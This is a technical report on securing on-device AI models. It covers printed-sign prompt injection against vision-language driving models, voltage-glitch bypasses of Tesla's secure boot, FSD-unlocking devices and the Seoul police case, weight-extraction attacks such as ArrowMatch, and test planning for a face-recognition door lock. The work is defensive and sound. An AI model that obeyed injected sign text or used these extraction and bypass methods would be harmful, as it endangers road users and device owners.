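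| Wang and colleagues | Four production cars | Stickers on signs, at 5 mph | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| Burbano and colleagues, DriveLM | GPT-4o and InternVL, with no vehicle | Signs added to street photographs | 81.8% and 54.7% |
| Burbano and colleagues, robot | Small robot car using GPT-4o | Printed signs in a hallway | 87.8% and 92.5% |

Press coverage has blurred these differences. The headline of The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a sign steering a car toward pedestrians, but the tests with pedestrians used a set of photographs instead of a real car.

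Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, told the journalist Adam Ismail that such an attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on a single vision-language model. According to Ismail's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026), Mobileye combines several models with fixed safety rules, and its cars give less weight to a new sign that other vehicles have not followed. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this answer, but a source at an unnamed self-driving company also told Ismail that no vision-language model yet had sole control of a production car.

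Burbano and colleagues write that commercial autonomous vehicles allow the use of general-purpose models, but they cite PX4, which is mainly drone software. Their results are good evidence of a weakness in models that carmakers may adopt, but they show little about cars now on the road. A future car could not avoid the problem by ignoring all text, because it would have to obey a road worker holding up a sign. The researchers conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation.

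### How a fault defeats a start-up check

An attacker who wants the driving software or its models has to get past secure boot. Secure boot starts with a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. This program loads the next one from a separate memory chip, checks the maker's signature, and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the one after it, so the whole sequence depends on the first check.

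A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs that voltage, which can make the processor skip an instruction or store a wrong value. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, explain how this can defeat a signature check. The check ends with an instruction that means, roughly, "if the signature is wrong, stop". If the processor skips that instruction, it runs the attacker's program, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature or break any encryption.

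Most attempts have no effect or crash the chip, but the attacker can restart it and try again. Kühnapfel and colleagues succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts on a single Autopilot chip, or about once in 206. They made about 33 attempts a second, so they succeeded roughly every six seconds. They had already tuned the attack, so an attacker starting from scratch would need much longer.

Bittner and colleagues had already attacked the Nvidia Tegra X2, a chip used in earlier Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. Using cheap equipment on a developer's board rather than a car, they reactivated a hidden start-up program meant for factory testing. This let them extract the chip's first boot program and the keys for decrypting later boot programs. Nvidia reproduced the results and said that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. Firmware updates cannot easily prevent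 the attack on chips already in use, because the weakness is in the hardware.

### What came out of Tesla's Autopilot computer

In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and a colleague presented a voltage-glitching attack that gave them root access to Tesla's Autopilot. According to the summary of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), they could extract program code and user data. They also extracted a key that is unique to each computer and authenticates it to Tesla's servers.

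Kühnapfel and colleagues later attacked the next version, Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. The attack was mostly the same, and they found no new countermeasures.

Hardware 4 protects the models' weights separately from the rest of the software. The car downloads the weights in encrypted form, and a safety processor decrypts their key. The decrypted weights stay in a protected part of memory used by the neural-network accelerator. But the key appears unencrypted in the safety processor's memory, and the researchers list it among the secrets an attacker can extract.

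| Secret in Hardware 4 | Purpose | Can an attacker extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Authenticates the computer to Tesla's servers | Yes |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the models' weights | Yes |
| Storage key | Decrypts the computer's storage | Uncertain |
| Chip's root key and other chip-level keys | Protect the other secrets | Apparently not |

The researchers' slides do not show a decrypted model, but someone with both the key and the encrypted download could probably decrypt the weights outside the car. The researchers describe this as a threat to Tesla's intellectual property and mention that outsiders could use the access to look for adversarial attacks. Given the white-box results of Wang and colleagues, an attacker with the weights would still have to show that an altered sign worked on a moving car.

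The attack requires the Autopilot computer on a workbench and the skill to remove small components from its circuit board. The slides show mostly hobby electronics but give no total cost. A car's owner, a repair shop or the buyer of a used Autopilot computer could have this kind of access, but a passer-by would not.

The effect of a glitch does not survive a restart. An attacker who wants lasting control has to repeat the attack each time the computer starts, or find another way to stay in the system. Bittner and colleagues suggest that a small device hidden inside the hardware could repeat the attack automatically. A dishonest mechanic would have to leave something behind in the car, which a later inspection might find.

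Crash investigators could also benefit from such access. According to the Chaos Computer Club summary, Tesla's protections keep its code and models from competitors, but they also keep outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash.

### Settings that root access cannot change

Earlier in 2023, the same group had glitched Tesla's infotainment computer. Werling and colleagues extracted the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers, as well as the keys to the owner's data, which can include contacts, places visited and Wi-Fi passwords. They also switched on rear-seat heaters that Tesla had locked in software.

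The heaters worked because the gateway in the test car accepted that setting without a signature. Tesla told the researchers that it had required a signature since software release 2022.44. To change a signed setting, an attacker needs root access to the infotainment computer and also has to find a flaw in the gateway.

Werling and colleagues assumed that their attacker had legitimate access to the car and wanted to use locked features without paying or to escape regulatory restrictions. They warned that selling hardware with software locks gives people a reason to attack it.

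### Devices that unlock Full Self-Driving

In 2026, Tesla owners in several countries began unlocking Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most advanced driver-assistance package. FSD still requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla fits the same computer in every car and uses a software lock to keep FSD off where regulators have not approved it. The owners bypassed the lock with devices that connect to the CAN bus, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*.

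Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026) reports that the devices typically cost €500 and imitate the signals that permit FSD. An owner could therefore unlock FSD without removing the driving computer or glitching its chip. Some distributors claim that unplugging the device returns the car to its original state.

In April 2026, Tesla began detecting these devices remotely and disabling FSD in the affected cars. It told owners that the car had detected an unauthorised device and switched off some driver-assistance functions for safety. Some owners reported permanent bans, even though they had bought FSD legitimately.

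Nobody has published a reliable count of the unlocked cars. Teslarati writes that more than 100,000 owners in China reportedly installed such modifications, but does not name a source.

### The police case in Seoul

The Korean case is better documented. Tesla launched FSD there in November 2025, at first only for US-built Model S and Model X cars. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving rolls out in Korea as authorities stress driver liability* (2025) explains that a trade agreement lets Korea import cars that meet US safety standards. Chinese-built Model 3 and Model Y cars lack the Korean certification they need. Tesla itself certified FSD as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so Korean law treats the car as an ordinary vehicle and holds the driver responsible for accidents.

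Few Tesla owners in Korea could use FSD legally. UA.News' *Seoul police investigate 80 Tesla drivers over FSD unlocking* gives two counts of eligible cars, 4,292 out of 180,684 from the government and 47,458 out of 229,311 from a research company. Most of the gap is probably due to timing. According to Segye Ilbo's *중국산 테슬라에 ‘FSD’ 몰래 켰다…80명 무더기 송치*, the lower figure is from the end of April, and in July Tesla extended FSD to US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars that it had sold in Korea before switching to Chinese production.

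Tesla Korea reported the software weakness to the government in late March. On 31 March the transport ministry warned owners that unlocking FSD could be a crime. ZDNet Korea's *국토부, 테슬라 FSD 무단 활성화 수사 의뢰* (2026) reports that attempts continued but fell sharply in April after Tesla began disabling the feature, and that on 23 April the ministry asked the police to investigate. By 28 April, a member of parliament's office had counted 85 attempts in South Korea.

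On 27 October, Seoul police announced a case against 80 people and said they had seized 21 devices. One suspect had bought a European-made device, and another, an IT worker, had built his own from code published online. Suspects had also shared advice on how to keep the car from recording that they had unlocked FSD.

Reports disagree on whether the police arrested these people. Mint's *Tesla FSD crackdown* (2026) uses "booked" in its headline but "arrested" in its text. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode* also uses "booked", meaning formally registered as suspects. Segye Ilbo writes that the police caught them and referred their cases to prosecutors. None of these reports mentions custody or convictions, so "80 suspects referred to prosecutors" is the safest description.

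The police accuse them of violating the Motor Vehicle Management Act, which bans people from changing, installing, adding or deleting software without authorisation if this may affect a vehicle's safe operation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $15,000). The ministry also said a car with unapproved FSD would count as failing the safety standards under Article 29.

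The ministry and police treat unlocking FSD as a software change. A defendant might argue that a plug-in device only sends signals and does not change the installed software. The ban is broadly worded, but the available reports do not mention a court ruling on this point.

### The same model with a different permission

The devices changed whether the car was allowed to use the driving model, and nothing in these reports suggests that the owners altered the model itself. A tester who compared the model file's hash with that of Tesla's original, or ran both models on the same pictures, would probably find no difference. Unlocking FSD requires no machine-learning knowledge, whereas VillainNet, the backdoor that activates in chosen driving conditions, requires someone to poison the model.

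An unaltered model can still be unsafe in a car it has not been approved for. The police said the investigation had confirmed risks, including that FSD could misread driving conditions or act against the driver's intentions. They did not report a crash or publish test results, so it is unclear how much more dangerous FSD was in these cars than in approved ones.

The attackers were the cars' owners, who had the physical access they needed. Other road users shared the danger without agreeing to it. Tesla could respond because its cars send data to its servers and accept commands from them, but that connection also gives owners a reason to hide the evidence, as some of the Korean suspects tried to do.

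Buyers of the devices also take a risk, because they connect hardware from an unknown maker to a network that carries steering and braking commands, and most cannot check what else the device might send.

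## Choosing protections and knowing what each one leaves open

Tesla encrypts the weights of its driving model, but this did not stop owners from unlocking Full Self-Driving, because they changed a permission, not the model. A protection has to match the attack, and published research offers far more protections against some attacks than against others. In May 2026, Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. About half of the defence papers dealt with model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers was dedicated to them.

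A designer who searches the literature for defences against adversarial attacks will mostly find ways to hide the model's weights. Hiding them makes adversarial examples harder to prepare, but the model still makes the mistakes that such examples exploit. Other defences include adversarial training, which is an established technique, and VeilNN, which appeared in 2026 and gives each user a different version of the model. FakeNN, a scheme in the sample that mainly targets theft, also claims to counter adversarial attacks.

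### Encryption and key storage

File encryption adds little delay and stops people who only download the package, but not those who read the decrypted copy from memory. Tools for finding that copy have improved. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 21 encrypted models in 403 apps from Google Play. Its tool recovered 19 of them, while the 2021 method of Sun and colleagues recovered seven. The sample is small, and the tool failed where it did not recognise an app's decryption functions, so unusual encryption still slows attackers down.

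If the key that decrypts a model is in the app package, anyone who downloads the app can find it. Some chips can instead hold the key in hardware and decrypt data on request without revealing the key. A model file copied from such a device is useless elsewhere, but an attacker with root access can make the same request as the app, or wait for the app to make it and copy the decrypted model. Attackers could still extract the key from Tesla's Hardware 4, even though it also protects the decrypted weights.

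Giving each device its own key limits the damage from one stolen key, but if every device runs the same model, an attacker who decrypts one copy has the model used on all of them.

### Disguising the model or tying it to its app

Obfuscation leaves the model readable in principle but hard to understand. ModelObfuscator renames the model's operations, hides the weights inside them, and adds layers and shortcuts that do not affect its output. These changes hinder tools that parse the file and attacks that need the model's gradients. According to Huang and colleagues, ModelObfuscator slows the model by about 1 per cent, increases memory use by about 20 per cent, and adds 3.2 to 59.8 MB to the app.

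An attacker can get around this protection by observing the model while it runs. The protection's developers responded with DynaMO, which pairs randomly chosen operations so that they give the right result only together. In a simplified case, one operation would store a weight of 0.3 as 0.6, and a later one would halve the result. With DynaMO, an attacker could still extract 52.52 per cent of the weights, down from 98.76 per cent, and memory use rose by 28.1 per cent.

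CustomDLCoder replaces the model file with generated C or C++ code. Researchers have already reconstructed models from the output of another compiler, so this will probably delay attackers but not keep the model secret.

All three tools have to leave the model's answers unchanged, which Huang and colleagues see as the basic limit of obfuscation. The parts the developer has hidden must come together in memory each time the device uses the model. An attacker can also call the app's own code without undoing the obfuscation, as DeMistify does.

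Besides checking the model's hash, MMGuard ties the model to one app. It rewrites some layers so that they work properly only with a key calculated from the app's signature. A thief who moves the model to another app gets poor predictions. The tool worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps. It lengthened start-up by 50 to 69 per cent, or 449 milliseconds on average. The key calculation, like the hash check, runs on the attacker's phone, so an attacker who can rewrite the app can record the key.

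### Running the whole model in a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a model's weights from an attacker who has root access, which encryption and obfuscation cannot do. The usual objection is that it slows inference. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran the image network AlexNet on a desktop PC at 6.56 images a second inside Intel's SGX and 495.27 on an unprotected graphics processor. In *LoRO*, Xiong et al. (2025) put the latency of fully shielded models at 112 times normal. Much of the slowdown occurs because an ordinary TEE runs on the main processor and cannot use the accelerator.

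*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave the TEE access to an accelerator and ran language models with up to eight billion parameters inside TrustZone, Arm's TEE for mobile devices. TrustZone can protect only contiguous blocks of memory, and the largest model needed about 8 GB, on phones that have 24 GB at most. The phone can reserve that memory permanently, which leaves less for other apps, or free it on demand, which makes the user wait. In the team's test, a simple version of the on-demand approach took 11.6 seconds before the model could start, including up to 4.2 seconds for freeing memory and 0.9 seconds for decryption.

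A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM decrypts later layers while the chip computes earlier ones. To share the accelerator safely, TZ-LLM leaves the accelerator's main driver, about 60,000 lines of code, outside the TEE, where a flaw would do less harm. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs inside the TEE and starts the protected jobs. Compared with an unprotected model that loads in the same staggered way, TZ-LLM took on average 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce its first output and generated the rest 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly.

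These figures come from an Orange Pi development board, not a phone. The team also excluded side channels and physical attacks on memory, because TrustZone does not encrypt the memory it protects. They therefore don't claim to stop an owner who opens the case and reads the memory chip. GuardiaNN, another TrustZone design that Huang and colleagues describe, reduces this risk by keeping the model encrypted in main memory.

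For Arm chips already in use, ASGARD instead uses virtualisation to bring the accelerator inside the protected area, with "near-zero run-time overhead", according to its developers' abstract, reposted by Security Boulevard (2026). That probably refers to inference rather than to everything else on the phone. When Wang and colleagues considered virtualisation for TZ-LLM, they found that the extra step in every memory access slowed ordinary apps by 2.0 per cent on average and 9.8 per cent at worst.

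App developers can rarely use designs like these yet. Huang and colleagues note that phones lack a widely adopted way to run arbitrary models in a TEE without special work by the developer.

### Why split models leak

Designers who cannot fit a whole model into the TEE often split the model. The TEE runs the part they consider sensitive, and a faster chip outside the TEE runs the rest.

But most developers start from a public model. If its weights are W, fine-tuning on private data changes them to W + Δ. The developer wants to protect Δ, which is usually spread over all the layers. Suppose the model has ten layers and the TEE hides only the last one. An attacker can copy the nine exposed layers, which contain their share of Δ, and take the tenth from the public model. Only that tenth layer lacks the fine-tuning, and a little training on the victim model's outputs corrects most of the difference.

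Zhang, Gong and colleagues tried this on five published schemes, allowing the attacker fewer queries than 1 per cent of the number of training examples. The last column below gives the stolen copy's accuracy as a multiple of the accuracy achieved against a fully shielded model, averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset.

| Scheme | What stays in the TEE | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Average multiple |
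|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.91% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.55% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.94% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.92% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | 91.58% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice, the team's own design | Everything trained on private data | 31.40% | 1.23 |
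| Full shielding | The whole model | 19.88% | 1.00 |

The figure for full shielding is low partly because the attack used few queries. An attacker who owns the device can make many more, so full shielding protects less than the last row suggests.

To reduce theft to the level of full shielding, the four schemes with an adjustable split had to run between 82 and 95 per cent of the computation inside the TEE, on average. The share needed was also hard to predict. When the TEE hid the last layers of AlexNet, 39 per cent was enough for one dataset, but another required 100 per cent. These results also make DynaMO's 52.52 per cent less reassuring, because an attacker might fill in the missing weights from the public model.

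TEESlice splits the model before training it. The developer leaves a public model unchanged, adds small layers called slices, and trains only the slices on private data. The slices run in the TEE, while most of the public model runs outside it, where an attacker who reads the weights learns only what was already public.

The data passing between the two parts also needs protection. For a linear layer g with input h, the TEE adds random numbers r before sending the input out, then subtracts their effect from the reply:

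g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

If g(a, b) = 2a + 3b, h = (4, 1) and r = (7, 5), the outside chip receives only h + r = (11, 6) and returns 40. The TEE subtracts g(r) = 29 and gets 11, the correct value of g(h).

This saves time only if someone has calculated g(r) in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in language-model schemes that prepare such noise beforehand, so anyone adopting TEESlice should check whether it has the same weaknesses.

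On average, TEESlice ran 4.95 per cent of the computation inside the TEE. On the desktop PC it was 6 to 47 times faster than full shielding, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected model. Accuracy barely changed on average, though one network fell from 79.94 to 76.79 per cent. Zhang and colleagues consider the protection equal to full shielding, although the stolen copies were somewhat more accurate in eight of the 12 cases. The larger drawback is that developers have to plan for TEESlice before training and can't add it to a finished model.

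Two other designs keep the split but choose more carefully what to hide. TensorShield hides the groups of weights that its analysis finds matter most. Huang and colleagues report that it comes close to the protection of a full TEE and runs up to 25.35 times faster than earlier TEE designs, though it first needs 23 to 85 minutes of measurements on the hardware. NNSplitter hides only 0.002 per cent of the weights, and the exposed part alone is 10 per cent accurate, but that is before an attacker tries to repair it with the public model. Zhang's team defeated Magnitude that way, even though Magnitude hid a share of the weights 500 times as large.

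### Disguised weights and ArrowMatch

Several schemes for language models follow ShadowNet's approach. The TEE disguises the large weight matrices, a graphics processor multiplies with the disguised versions, and the TEE corrects the results. The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication itself. Many schemes therefore only reorder the columns of a matrix and multiply each column by a secret number.

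*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses an attack called ArrowMatch to show why this is not enough. A column is a list of numbers, so it has a direction, like an arrow. Reordering and rescaling the columns leaves each one's direction unchanged, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. Suppose fine-tuning turns the public column (3, 4) into (3.1, 4.0), and the disguise doubles this to (6.2, 8.0). The result still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), so an attacker with the public model can tell which column it came from. In the paper's tests, attacks on disguised models did 1.67 times as well as attacks on fully shielded ones, compared with 1.70 times for models with no protection.

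The same paper proposed a countermeasure, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret direction to each column so that the arrows no longer line up. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only about 10 per cent better than against a fully shielded model, and inference was 2.83 times faster than with full shielding. The team also argued that undoing this change was as hard as Learning with Errors, a well-known problem in cryptography.

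ArrowCloak held for about a year, until *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) described an attack on it. The preprint also rejects the designers' cryptographic argument, because they had only rewritten ArrowCloak in notation similar to that of Learning with Errors, without showing that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. The attack works because all the columns share one secret direction, which an attacker can detect by analysing the whole matrix. After removing that direction, the researchers matched at least 99.92 per cent of the columns without querying the victim. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 per cent of test inputs. Adding more secret directions made the copies worse but hardly affected the matching.

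In September, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a single attack that works on ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. LoRO had looked attractive because its latency was only 1.49 times the normal level. The attack compares the different disguised versions that a device produces as it changes its keys, so changing keys gives the attacker more evidence. The team proposes a stronger disguise but tested it only against the original version of this attack, and does not claim that it is secure in general. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues also judge existing disguises to be either slow or insecure, and propose another.

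Other researchers have yet to confirm the two preprints, but the history gives little reason to rely on such a disguise in a product that will be in service for ten years. A maker can replace a broken scheme in an update, but cannot recall models that people have already copied. However, all these attacks assume a public starting model, so a developer who trained the whole model privately is less exposed to them, though at much greater expense.

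### Watermarks

A watermark lets an owner show that a suspect product contains a stolen model. The owner alters the model so that inputs with a secret mark produce a chosen wrong answer, then tries such inputs on the suspect product. THEMIS can watermark the model in a finished app, so an app store could do this for developers. Huang and colleagues used it to watermark 327 of the 403 apps they tried. They attribute the 76 failures to encrypted models that the tool could not extract and to measures against repackaging. The tool failed to extract only two models, so measures against repackaging must account for nearly all of the failures.

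The watermark lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when there was plenty of suitable data, but by as much as 12.76 points when there were neither labels nor data for the model's task.

Huang and colleagues warn in their later review that a thief can spoil the watermark evidence by converting the model to another format or by filtering its inputs and outputs. The THEMIS team did not test whether further training removes the watermark, reasoning that mobile models cannot be trained. REOM had already shown that they can, so this test is still needed.

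The watermark is also a backdoor. In the team's demonstration, a traffic-sign app classified a marked stop sign as a different sign, such as "go straight". Anyone who learns the mark can cause the same mistake, so a maker should not put this kind of watermark in a model that opens doors or steers cars.

### Secure boot, signed updates and attestation

Hiding a model does not stop someone from replacing it. Secure boot and signed updates guard against that and add no overhead during inference. The maker's signature has to cover the model, the threshold and the settings as well as the operating system. The device should also block downgrades to earlier versions, because old software with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

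Even so, an attacker can get past these checks with voltage glitching, a backdoored model that the maker has signed, or a change to the model in memory after start-up.

Attestation lets a device prove what software it is running. A server sends a random number, and the TEE signs it together with a hash of the software. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old reply. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2025 scheme for very small devices that produces separate signed statements about the device and the model. IoTCloak, also for small devices, uses hardware that reacts when a program tries to write to the model's memory. For language models, *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) describes a signature in the model's intermediate results that the TEE checks to detect a substituted model.

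A maker can also withhold the model until the device passes a check. Offline Model Guard, for example, verifies the protected environment before sending it an encrypted model.

A model that passes attestation can still receive false input, such as the tax fraudsters' videos. Someone who extracts a device's signing key may be able to answer attestation checks in its place. Attestation also relies on the server refusing service when a check fails, which has no effect on a door unit that works without a connection.

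### Four designs and three kinds of device

Designers disagree about which protection to rely on when the others fail. Some would treat every shipped model as public and secure the decision elsewhere in the system. Others would make the model harder to copy, trust hardware isolation, or keep the valuable part on a server. The best argument for each approach depends on the device.

| Design | Microcontroller | Phone | Car |
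|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as public | The chip has little power to spare for hiding it | Many apps' models are readable already | Fixed safety rules and other sensors can overrule a wrong answer |
| Make copying expensive | Blocking memory read-out needs little computing power | Encryption stops mass collection from app stores | It delays competitors while the maker prepares the next model |
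| Isolate the model in hardware | A small model may fit entirely | The phone's maker controls both the TEE and the accelerator | The maker chooses the computer and has power and space for it |
| Keep the valuable part on a server | The server can run a model too large for the chip | A bank's identity check needs a connection anyway | A server can withdraw permission for a function |

Treating the model as public has the best record, in the sense that the maker doesn't rely on a secret that attackers could uncover. The maker instead spends the money on securing the lock's wiring, signing its settings and limiting what the model's answer can trigger. This doesn't help a company that sells the model itself. It also lets attackers prepare adversarial examples sooner than they could if the model were secret.

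One argument for making models harder to copy is that most attackers give up easily. A competitor who would unpack a readable model in an afternoon may not spend weeks on an obfuscated one. But it takes only one person to extract the model and publish it.

Hardware isolation is the only design that keeps the model's weights on the device and still resists an attacker with root access. However, its security claims often do not cover attacks by an owner with laboratory equipment, and manufacturers cannot easily fix a flaw in a chip they have already sold.

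Running the model on a server keeps the weights entirely out of the device owner's reach, but it requires a connection, adds delay and creates a privacy problem. Designers who move only part of the model to a server face the problem that defeated DarkneTZ. If the layers left on the device were privately fine-tuned, they reveal most of the model even when the last layer is in a data centre, so the device should hold only public layers.

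Microcontrollers limit the choice of protections. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Huckelberry and others, which found obfuscation and even standard network encryption too demanding for such chips, but secure boot, memory read-out protection and adversarial training feasible. Researchers have used electromagnetic signals to recover the weights of the small networks that run on these chips, so a maker would do well to use secure boot and read-out protection but still plan for the model to leak.

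For phones, the choice of protection depends on whether a company makes the phone or only an app. A phone maker can build something like TZ-LLM, and has a reason to if it ships a costly language model. An app developer can encrypt the model, though a determined attacker will probably still copy it, and can leave decisions about money to a server.

A server can't take over a car's braking or lane keeping, because the car has to react even without a connection. But it can control which features the car may use, as Tesla did when it remotely disabled Full Self-Driving. Hardware isolation is a reasonable way to protect the maker's investment, but owners keep cars for many years and can remove the computer, so the argument that the car is safe has to hold even if someone has a copy of the model.

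The door unit is most like the microcontroller and the car in this respect. It has to work offline, strangers can reach it, and thousands of other buildings may use the same face-recognition model. Its maker should encrypt the model if the supplier's licence requires it. But moving the lock's drive circuit indoors and making it accept only authenticated commands would protect residents more than any scheme for hiding the model's weights.

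## Testing the result and meeting the rules

Testing the door unit can show only that a particular kind of attacker, with a stated amount of time and access, failed to get in. Somebody then has to decide whether that is enough. The assessor and the maker should agree on the pass conditions before testing starts, because once the unit has failed, it is tempting to call the attack unrealistic.

### A test for every exposed part

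The table below lists the nine assets from the earlier exposure table, starting with the easiest to attack. The order reflects the money, time, skill and access an attacker needs, as well as the risk of arrest. The order and the time limits are estimates for this imagined unit, and another product would need its own.

| Asset and attacker | Test | Pass condition | Remaining risk | Who accepts it |
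|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: vandal | Cover the lens, then cut the power and the network | Strangers stay out; residents can enter with a card and always leave | Anyone can still disable face recognition | Building owner |
| Signal to the lock: burglar with tools | Give a tester ten minutes with the unit and the wiring behind it | The lock stays shut | Force against the door itself | Building owner |
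| Camera input: visitor | Make 300 independent attempts with each type of false face | No entry, and a pause after five failures | Up to about 1% per attempt, and types nobody tried | Building owner, using the maker's figures |
| Model file: competitor, or burglar preparing a false face | Search the firmware, then the memory of a running unit | No working copy in ten days, or a written decision to treat the model as public | A better-equipped laboratory | Maker and model supplier |
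| Entry log and live picture: remote attacker | Try every network service without a valid login | The unit gives out no data and obeys no command | Undiscovered software flaws | Maker |
| Model, threshold or comparison code: dishonest installer | Change each one using the installer's password | The unit refuses, or reports the change to the building manager | An extra face enrolled through the normal menu | Building manager |
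| Face templates: thief | Give a laboratory a switched-off unit for ten days | No readable templates | Techniques discovered later | Building owner, who chose to collect faces |
| Data between camera and model: malicious app | Install a test app with ordinary rights | The app can neither read nor replace pictures | A new flaw that gives the app root access | Maker |
| Updates: remote attacker | Offer the unit altered, unsigned and outdated updates, and review who can use the signing key | The unit refuses all of them, and no employee can sign alone | Theft of the key | Maker's board |

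The maker should spend first on fixing the flaws that are easiest to exploit, but the tests don't have to follow the same order. For example, stealing a signing key is the most difficult attack in the table, but a tester can offer the unit a badly signed update on the first day, in a few minutes.

Some pass conditions affect each other. Pausing face recognition after five failed attempts slows down an attacker with a mask, but it also lets a vandal trigger the pause deliberately. Residents therefore need the card in any case.

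The attacker's cost per door also depends on how many doors he wants to open. Suppose it costs €60,000 to develop a false face that works on this product, and €40 to repeat the attack at each door. One entry costs €60,040, far too much for an ordinary burglary, but across 1,000 doors each entry costs €100. Protection for a single building is probably sufficient if an ordinary break-in is cheaper than any attack on the unit. The maker can't rely on that comparison if the attack works remotely or on every unit, because ordinary break-ins have to be done in person, one door at a time.

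The person who accepts a risk should have the authority and the budget to reduce it. The building owner can move the wiring but cannot retrain the model. Residents bear much of the harm but control neither the wiring nor the model, so the owner should tell them what the tests found and let them use a card instead of face recognition.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5 per cent:

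(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 attempts the exact limit is 0.99 per cent. A unit that let in 1 per cent or more of such attempts would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence describes how reliably the test catches bad units, not the probability that this unit is safe.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of entry within five tries at that limit |
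|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 150,000 | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 0.01% |

A single success in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Bringing it back to 1 per cent would take about 475 attempts in total with no further successes, and the tester should have planned for this beforehand. A maker who repeats the 300 attempts ten times and publishes the best run has a roughly 40 per cent chance of passing a unit whose true rate is 1 per cent. Good products can also fail, since a unit with a true rate of 0.1 per cent will show at least one success in about a quarter of such tests.

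Attempts are rarely independent. Showing one photograph to one unit 300 times in the same light is closer to a single attempt. Suppose the testers copy the faces of 30 people and try each copy ten times. If ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same person, a common approximation for the number of independent attempts is

300 / (1 + 9ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 this gives about 55, and the upper limit rises to about 5.5 per cent. The testers cannot measure ρ from a run with no successes, so it is safer to use more people, photographs, units and lighting conditions than to repeat the same few combinations.

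The limit also applies only to the types of attack the testers tried. Three hundred attempts divided among ten kinds of mask leave 30 for each, so one kind could still work nearly a tenth of the time. A real attacker can pick the kind that works best and, with a copy of the model, can search for a false face that no random sample would contain. The 3/n rule is therefore much better for estimating the risk from a visitor holding up a photograph than the risk from this attacker.

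The rule is mostly irrelevant to software flaws, because a unit that accepts one unsigned update fails, however many others it refused. Fault injection depends on chance, but attackers can repeat it very quickly. In the attack on Tesla's Hardware 4, about one glitch in 206 succeeded, at 33 attempts a second. A tester who stopped after 300 attempts would have finished in nine seconds and had a 23 per cent chance of seeing no success. Even a full day without a success at that speed would rule out only attacks that succeed within about eight hours on average, and only if the tester had tuned the equipment as well as an attacker would.

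### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software whose foreseeable use includes a connection to another device or a network. This includes the door unit and any server from its maker that the unit needs for one of its functions. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker's product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, come with secure default settings, and protect the integrity of its data, commands, programs and configuration. For the door unit, the integrity requirement should cover the model file, the threshold and the signal to the lock.

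The Act does not mention adversarial examples or fake faces, but it defines a vulnerability broadly, as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as exploitable only if attackers could use it "under practical operational conditions". A face lock that opens to a printed photograph seems to qualify, while a laboratory attack that fails when the camera moves slightly may not. Market authorities and courts have not settled this yet.

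Biometric readers, smart door locks and security cameras are on the Act's list of "important" products, which face a stricter conformity assessment. A phone is not on the list merely because it contains a face reader. The maker must keep the risk assessment and test reports in the technical documentation, and warn users of foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks. The test plan above would supply much of this information.

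Makers must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or longer if the product can be expected to stay in use longer. They must tell buyers the month and year when this support ends. The buyer of a door unit should compare that date with how long the unit will probably stay on the wall.

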